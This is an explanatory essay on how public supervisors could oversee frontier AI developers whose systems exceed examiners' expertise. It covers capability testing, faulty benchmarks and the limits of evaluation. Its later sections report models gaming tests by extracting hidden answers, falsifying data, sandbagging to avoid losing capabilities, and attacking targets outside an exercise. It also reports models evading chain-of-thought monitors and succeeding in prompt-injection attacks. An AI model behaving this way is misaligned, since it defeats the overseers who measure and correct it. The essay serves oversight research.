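# How supervisors can oversee AI systems that exceed their examiners' expertise

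## What a supervisor does and the three ways its examiners can be outmatched

Supervision is a form of regulation in which a public body has continuing access to a firm's non-public information and discretion to act on what it learns. It is oldest in banking, where the United States government has employed examiners since the Civil War. Several scholars and commentators now want to extend it to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examiners are the supervisor's staff who inspect a firm and judge its risks. At a frontier developer, they may understand the technology less well than the people who build it, who may not fully understand it themselves.

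### Supervision, rules, approval and audit

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills divides supervision into the power to gather information and the discretion to decide how to respond. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data, all without opening a formal investigation. If they see something worrying, they can offer informal advice, require a change, delay a product launch or begin enforcement. They need discretion to act on what they learn, and they need access so that they don't have to rely on what the firm chooses to publish. Discretion also encourages firms to share information, since a firm that is open with its supervisor can hope for more lenient treatment.

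In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2025) described a bank supervisor's duty as identifying weaknesses before they threaten a bank's solvency and perhaps spread to other banks. He said supervisors also look across the whole banking system for risks that many banks share, which no single bank is well placed to see.

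Agencies write rules for everyone, while supervisors make judgement calls about particular firms, mostly in private. Peter Conti-Brown, who teaches financial regulation at the Wharton School and co-wrote a history of American bank supervision, drew this distinction in a 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication. A supervisor may conclude that one of two banks with identical balance sheets on paper is deteriorating while the other is growing. The supervisor may also tell a bank to stop doing something that breaks no written rule, a practice nicknamed "supervision by the raised eyebrow".

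Product approval focuses the state's attention on a model's release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator with power to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A supervisor may also have that power, but it oversees the developer both before and after release. Developers use models internally before they sell them, and Wills sees it as an advantage of supervision that officials could learn about these uses and about unannounced advances.

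A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture under accounting standards and reports an opinion to the shareholders. The standards set most of the auditor's questions in advance, and the auditor cannot order the company to run its business differently. Supervisors, by contrast, choose many of their own questions and can insist on changes.

All this discretion has drawbacks. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for firms about how to comply, officials who become too deferential to an industry that pays better than government does, and a store of company secrets that attracts thieves. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision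 could achieve it. With AI developers, the last condition is the hardest to meet because it depends on what examiners can find out.

### Three gaps between examiner and firm

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model write the software that monitors its other models for dangerous behaviour. Three separate problems can make it hard for an examiner to find out whether this software works.

The first is an **information gap**, in which the firm knows facts about its systems that it has not shown the examiner. Perhaps nobody has told the examiner that an AI model wrote the monitor, or that engineers found the monitor failing last month and recorded this in an internal channel. Anyone at the firm who had read that channel could explain the problem to the examiner in five minutes.

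In a **skill gap**, the company's staff understand the technology better than the examiner does. Suppose the company now hands over everything, including the code, test results and internal messages. The monitor caught 98 per cent of the dangerous behaviour in the tests. A company engineer would notice that no test included a model trying to switch the monitor off, but the examiner accepts the high score without noticing the omission.

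The **capability gap** exists when the system does things that neither the examiner nor the firm's staff can check unaided. For example, the monitoring software might run to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a style no engineer at the company would have used. Even if the examiner has all the files and is as good as the company's best people, none of them can say with confidence whether the code contains a serious flaw, or whether the model that wrote it planted one.

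The labour market provides good evidence of the skill gap. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. The information gap exists almost by definition for any private company, though its size depends on the law. The capability gap is harder to measure from outside. Notes on a March 2026 *WSJ Opinion* article by the economist Roland Fryer include a remark that points towards it, that companies sometimes "don't even know their own type", as when a start-up is still learning how its own system behaves. In the economics of regulation, a firm's type is what it knows about itself and the regulator does not, such as how risky its product is. Much of the theory is about giving firms reasons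 to reveal it. Fryer likewise advises regulators to build systems that coax the black box open and reward truth, but rewards cannot get a firm to reveal what it does not know.

For the same reason, closing one gap may do little to close the others. A law that gives examiners every document closes the information gap but leaves them with more material than they can interpret. Hiring the company's best engineers closes the skill gap in the monitoring example, but those engineers could not vouch for the code when they worked at the company, and they still could not as examiners. Even a perfect method for checking code would not help an examiner who had received last year's version of the code.

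The gaps also worsen one another. Examiners who lack skill do not know which documents to ask for, so they learn less from their formal access than they should. They also rely on the firm's summaries, and the firm decides what those include. Some of what looks like a shortage of information is therefore a shortage of examiners who can recognise which documents matter.

### Proposals for bank-style supervision of AI developers

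Under Wills's scheme, a statute would ban companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could then ask for more information, observe meetings and examine particular systems. At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practice among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Supervisors would have these powers from the start but use them heavily only later, if at all, which Wills thinks suits a field in which many of the worst risks are still speculative.

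Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) brought the idea to a wider public in May 2026 with a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Regulation Needs a 'Bank Examiner'*. In passages reproduced in a hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere*, they argue that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, too important to leave to the market and "too dynamic for one-time approval". Examiners often work inside the banks they oversee, and banks tell them things that the banks could not safely make public. For AI, the two professors suggest a supervisor funded by industry fees, with leaders whom the Senate confirms and the president can remove, and an expert staff partly insulated from daily politics. That August, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), Conti-Brown presented stress testing alongside supervision as a way to manage the risks of AI companies.

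Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, also gave stress tests a prominent place in the version he published in the Financial Times in September 2026. He was responding to Amodei's promise to let outside experts work inside Anthropic with badges, computers and almost full access. Hughes instead wants a team of public examiners, under a new regulatory office, at each frontier laboratory from the first stages of a model's design. The largest American banks must show each year that they could survive a severe recession. Similarly, an AI developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of a power grid, a payment network or transport. The company would not see the scenario beforehand.

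These proposals ask different things of examiners. Wills wants them to have enough technical expertise to engage seriously with developers. He accepts that governments are often unwilling to match industry pay, but hopes that public service and real decision-making authority will attract talented people. Conti-Brown and Werbach would protect experts from political pressure, and fees from rich companies might help to pay them, but they assume that such experts can be found. Hughes asks the most: staff who thoroughly understand the technology and are bold enough to use their enforcement powers. Because AI changes so quickly, he would also move lead examiners to another company after three years, rather than the five that the office supervising national banks allows. Rotation is a sensible guard against examiners growing too close to a firm, but it also loses some of what they have learned about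 it, and with AI developers that knowledge may be scarcer than independence.

Dean Ball, who helped shape AI policy in the Trump White House, described a less demanding model on the podcast Central Air. The government would set rules for how AI companies write their own rules, much as banks write their own credit policies under public rules on credit risk. Examiners would judge a company's procedures more than its models. The podcast's hosts found the theory plausible but some of its implications worrying, since banks still sometimes fail after hundreds of years of trial and error in regulating them.

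All of these proposals directly address the information gap and treat the skill gap as a recruitment problem, but none does much about the capability gap. Hughes's shutdown drill probably comes closest, because an examiner can see whether the staff regain control even if the examiner can't explain how the model works. But the drill tests the company's control only under the conditions someone thought to set up, and it doesn't show what the model might do under others.

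The strongest objection is that the state is the wrong body to make this sort of judgement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from frontier models are real, but says that existing government institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate" them. It would leave most of the technical work to specialised private bodies under public agencies and keep coercive decisions for government. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* also argues that evaluating a model is a technical problem, and that governments have some expertise but the private sector has more.

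Wills answers that supervision is well established in fields where private firms know more than the government does, including aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection. He also sees a supervisor's initial lack of expertise as a reason to begin, because supervisors acquire expertise through close contact with firms. A supervisor that sees several developers can compare them, which none of the developers' own staff can do.

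This is a good reply for the information and skill gaps. In an aircraft factory somebody usually understands the wing, and the inspector has to get that person to explain it and notice when the explanation is poor. The precedents are much weaker for the capability gap, where nobody at the firm understands the system either. But the objection is also somewhat weaker there. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. If that is right, handing the work to private bodies would ease the skill gap but leave the capability gap roughly as it was.

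Examiners can also fail for reasons other than a lack of expertise. *Experts Everywhere* blames the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic banks partly on supervisors who missed an elementary mistake, borrowing short and lending long. Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have also sometimes found the danger and then not acted effectively. Better-trained examiners would help catch elementary mistakes but would do little about the failure to act.

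### Who holds such powers now

Of the three jurisdictions, the European Union comes closest to full supervision. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to start using these powers in August 2026, so there is little practice to judge them by.

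In the United States, evaluating AI models and restricting them fall to different parts of the government. Hatheway notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's evaluator of AI models, works through voluntary agreements with developers. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for sharing models with federal evaluators, which a Hoover Institution paper also describes as voluntary. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to the models it had just released, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Officials can therefore stop a model, at least for a time, under a law written for another purpose, but they have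 no standing right to inspect the company.

The federal government has considered more permanent arrangements. In July 2026, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the administration was weighing an independent regulator, modeled on the securities industry's self-regulatory body, that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, would require the largest developers to hire federally accredited evaluators for continuing safety reviews. Hughes objects that this is still not public supervision, since the companies would choose and pay their own assessors. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart were still calling on Congress to create an expert agency. Some states have passed their own laws, and obligations on frontier developers took effect in 2026.

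Britain's AI Security Institute is a public body with technical staff but no supervisory powers. It tests models that developers agree to share, and it has no statutory right to demand a model, a document or an interview, or to delay a release.

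## Testing what a system can do, and where the tests stop informing

Britain's institute can learn a good deal about a model by testing it, even without the power to demand documents. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, usually on set tasks with scored results. Such tests appeal to supervisors because an examiner can see that a model has broken into a computer without understanding how the model works. But somebody has to design the tasks, notice when they go wrong and decide what the results imply, and these jobs get harder as models improve.

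### How an evaluation works

Testers begin by choosing a risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, prioritizes the risks of AI systems acting on their own, so it tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A tester worried about biological weapons would set problems in biology.

The tester then builds tasks that serve as proxies for the risk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that are self-contained and mostly scorable by computer. To measure each task's difficulty, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the result. These times probably overstate what an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the contractors start each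 task without prior context.

Next the tester tries to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. Staff try out scaffolds on a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, check whether it had enough room to finish, and look for runs in which it scored points without doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

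METR summarises the scores as a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time, measured by how long a person would take. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the fitted curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR at one point estimated the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

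The last step is to infer real-world ability from the test results. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that models do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. An examiner who assumed that a model with a two-hour time horizon could take over two-hour jobs from an experienced employee would therefore overestimate the model's ability.

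### Why a failed task proves little

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the cause may also be a poor scaffold, too little time, a faulty task or the model not trying. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model's test results can depend heavily on the set-up. When METR moved to new testing software, it compared five models on the same tasks under the old and new software (METR, January 2026). Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old software, where o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 under the new. An examiner who had only the new software would have recorded the lower figure for o3 and had no reason to doubt it.

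Short deadlines loosen the bound further. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

The same problem arises when testers look for bad behaviour. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes a hypothetical set of a hundred tests designed to make a model lie. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but passing every test shows only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Even if the tests were a random sample of real use, a model that lied 3 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all, and with millions of users it would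 tell many lies. Tests are never a random sample, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. The British institute has said that it will not designate any system as "safe".

### Running out of hard tasks

A test can locate the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. In its January update, METR raised the number of tasks in its collection from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks lowered the top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

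Within months this was no longer enough. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR thought it could still use the tasks to identify a model far ahead of the publicly known ones, but could no longer reliably measure such a model's horizon.

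In June, METR (2026) had a different problem testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs.

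| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust, and it is unclear which one a supervisor should prefer. Counting a cheat as a failure is reasonable if the model could not have done the task honestly, but some models may cheat on tasks they could have done honestly. And if an examiner is worried about hacking, the ability to extract hidden files is one of the things the test should measure.

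METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores provided by OpenAI, the model's developer, rather than on its own measurement.

Longer tasks would let the tests measure more capable systems, and METR is working on them. They are expensive, since timing people on a task of several weeks means paying several skilled people for several weeks each. Understanding AI also points out that tests of this kind use well-defined work that is easy to verify, while much of what people do over weeks or months is neither. Colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether someone did it well. Making the long tasks more realistic would therefore tell testers more about real work, but they would lose the clear score.

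### Errors in the test itself

Examiners also have to trust that a test marks answers correctly. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from experts, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, and when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one in 20 needed correction. In a later analysis, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be conservative.

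The true error rate was several times higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42 per cent of the set. The capability gap here affected the experts who wrote the test. They could write the problems but could not reliably check one another's answers, and the errors were found only with help from AI. A supervisor with a staff of good mathematicians would probably have missed them too.

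Some software tests have simply been faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from a public software project, asks for a fix, and checks it with tests the model has not seen. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review, of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 16 per cent of the full set. In one case the tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

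OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tried, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem statements from memory. The problems come from public code, which developers also use for training. Faulty tests lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and nobody could tell from the final percentage which effect was larger.

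OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety adopted it as a clearer signal of coding ability, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that an automated review with a final human check found 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1 per cent.

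By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers were right, only about 66 per cent of the tasks were sound, so a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 per cent of the test, even if it passed every sound one. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. Copying may explain other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories. A supervisor who had set a legal threshold at 75 per cent, for example, would have seen a model cross it without knowing how much of the score reflected real ability.

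### Models that recognise a test

Examiners also have to worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that can spot tests may behave differently when nobody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure both how well a model spots tests and how easy each test is to spot. In the British institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also checked whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use.

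The simplest measure is how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model in September, includes results from tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. At a high effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. OpenAI's own simulation, which used real tasks from its employees, seems to have been more convincing, with a rate of 9.6 per cent. The rate was 0.76 per cent in the original employee traffic, which came from several models.

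A test is less informative if a dangerous model can recognise it and behave well. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and has a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes only 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance of danger falls to about 2 per cent. If a dangerous model recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass 55 per cent of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 12 per cent. If it always recognised the test, a pass would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

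Apollo drew much the same conclusion. In one of its simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not think that low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra showed high awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model at all, for the same reason.

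Awareness of a test need not change a model's behaviour, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra also kept its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol when staff removed every case in which either model had mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't account for a model that recognises a test and doesn't write that down.

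A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. The British institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by adding malicious code to a public software project, and it still did so in 2 of 500 runs after the institute made the ban on internet access more explicit. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published the card.

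Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the form of this problem that matters most for tests of ability. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* listed sandbagging among GPT-5's deceptive tendencies, reporting that the model sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid having capabilities removed. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag on instruction without being caught by monitors built to detect it. This does not show that Astra is inclined to sandbag unprompted, and OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence comes from tests in which staff told the model to evade detection. But a supervisor who sees a low score on a dangerous task now has to consider sandbagging as a possible explanation, and it is the one that a better scaffold is least likely to rule out.

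### Reading what the model writes down

Examiners can look past a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. A model that fails a task on purpose may give the same wrong answer as one that can't do it, but its reasoning may reveal that the failure was deliberate. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for this sort of purpose. Apollo did not, and had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. Unless the law provides otherwise, the developer decides whether outsiders can read a model's reasoning.

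OpenAI measures how informative a model's written reasoning is by having a second model, the monitor, read it and answer a question whose answer staff already know, such as whether the first model used a hint. The monitor's score depends on both catching misbehaviour and clearing innocent cases. By this measure, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, largely because it wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two sets of tests. In some of those cases, a planted influence had shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently.

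A separate test measured how often models followed arbitrary instructions about how to reason. A model that can shape its reasoning at will could also leave out incriminating parts. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When told not to think about a history question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet room and still answered correctly.

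OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task in innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to misbehaviour that needs little thought. It also reports that, in one set of tests, a monitor given both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. But the amount Astra can do without writing anything down has grown a great deal, and a monitor given only the actions has trouble telling sandbagging from genuine failure.

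Several OpenAI researchers had already described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, according to Gizmodo. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared Astra's new architecture would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody could read, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still looking for the cause. It says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, without new ways to show that a model is well behaved.

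In June, METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's rather open misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught it. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks later, misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests, but it also recognised tests more often and wrote less revealing reasoning. OpenAI's explanation is better training, which is plausible and perhaps more likely. But the results also fit METR's worry, and more tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

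### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. In principle, this would work even when a model puts on an act or leaves things out of what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that all the models it covers internally distinguish tests from real use in at least some of their layers, the successive stages of the computation. An examiner might therefore detect awareness of a test that never appears in a model's writing.

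Researchers have also gone further and changed the activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is close to what an examiner would want, but Hua and colleagues had created the behaviour themselves, so they knew when the adjustment had worked. An examiner who made the same adjustment to an ordinary model and saw no change could not tell whether the model already behaved the same way in tests as with real users or the adjustment had failed.

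Interpretability also requires access to the model's internals, which companies guard closely, and people who can use the tools. Finding that a model represents something doesn't establish that the model acts on it, as Nayan and colleagues' results on awareness suggest. For now, interpretability is most useful as a check on a behavioural test. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, but presents this as research, not a ready replacement.

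### What a test can still settle

Tests can still prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model finds an unknown flaw in well-protected software and writes a program that exploits it, examiners can run the program and see that it works, even if none of them could have written it. This holds even if the model recognised the test, because recognising a test does not give it the skill. Examiners do have to rule out cheating, memorised answers and faulty scoring, but they can investigate these problems in a particular run. The proof is less direct in biology, where nobody should let a model finish making a weapon, so testers have to use safer tasks that resemble parts of the work.

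A test can also refute a company's general claim. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra never attacked a decoy system outside its assigned target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs. OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's result, and the British institute's simulation supported that warning, because Astra attacked outside targets there. It is unclear whether Astra thought those targets were real, but even so, no supervisor could accept a claim that the model always stays within bounds.

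Comparisons under fixed conditions are also useful. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that, with up to 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor can conclude that resistance to those attacks improved, and could require the company to repeat the test after each update.

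None of this lets a supervisor certify that a model lacks an ability. A sensible rule would therefore impose duties such as stronger security or a delayed release when a model's success on a test is verified, but would not exempt a company from those duties just because its model failed. The drawback is that the developer of a harmless model could not clear it by testing alone. The developer would need to offer other evidence, and examiners would need to be able to judge it.

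## How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

An examiner judging a developer's evidence is much like a patient whose two doctors disagree. The patient cannot learn enough medicine in time to settle the matter, so has to decide which doctor to believe. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

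### Evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that a novice can have good reasons to believe one expert over another without sharing either expert's reasons. He was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who thought that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments the experts make, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. An examiner of an AI system has some evidence of each kind, though often not much.

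A model will explain and defend its answer for as long as anyone asks, but many steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still learn something from how two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman regards quick, smooth answers as a much weaker sign of expertise, since well-coached witnesses give them too. They are hardly a sign at all in language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong. An examiner will therefore learn more from watching a capable opponent attack a model's answer than from the model's own explanation.

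Agreement is cheap to obtain, since an examiner can put the same question to several models, but its value depends on how independent they are. Let *H* be the claim that some code is safe, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that two experts each call it safe. Hearing both should multiply the odds on *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

Suppose the examiner starts with even odds that the code is safe, and the first expert passes 80 per cent of safe code and 40 per cent of unsafe code. Her approval doubles the odds, raising the chance that the code is safe to 67 per cent. Approval from an equally good expert who worked independently would double the odds again, raising the chance to 80 per cent. But if the second expert is just as likely to repeat the first expert's approval when it is wrong as when it is right, the second approval adds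 no evidence and the chance stays at 67 per cent. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples repeat whatever he believes. Two copies of one model come close to this, and models from rival companies may also share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not always true and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower's agreement might be informative if the follower had chosen carefully whom to follow and the examiner knew little about the leader. Copies of a model have made no such choice, so Goldman's warning seems sound for them.

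Test scores are the nearest thing a model has to credentials, and they have the faults described earlier. The people best placed to appraise a model informally are usually the engineers who built it, and they work for the developer. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer's interest in a favourable conclusion is at least easy to see. A model has no financial interest, but its training may have given it a tendency to please users or pass tests, which a register of interests wouldn't show.

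Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can only guess whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can check by looking up. Someone who has never studied astronomy can therefore recognise that an astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something. A model can build a track record in the same way if its results can soon be checked, for example by repeatedly finding software faults that engineers then confirm. But examiners mostly worry about rare disasters, for which there may be no record until it is too late. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the available record is often that of an earlier model. A model that recognises tests may also behave well mainly when its performance is being recorded.

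### Why checking can be easier than producing

All this evidence helps an examiner decide whom to trust. Sometimes the examiner can avoid that question by checking the answer itself.

Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, no matter who proposed the numbers or why. Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They put it in NP if a computer can check a "yes" answer that quickly when given the right evidence. A working program that breaks into a computer is also easily checked evidence, in this case that the computer is vulnerable.

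The advantage often disappears when a claim is negative. One working attack proves that a program has a flaw, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it has none. When a model has written monitoring software, the examiner cares about the claim that it has no flaws. The developer could support that claim with an argument detailed enough for a simple program to check every step. Or a second strong party could look for flaws and report what it finds to the examiner. Researchers have tried both approaches and made more progress with the first.

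### A machine-checked proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result took an average of roughly three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Human referees could not keep up with that pace, since they may take months to review a single paper.

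OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* estimates that about a third of the proofs have Lean code, while Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, puts the share at around 45 per cent.

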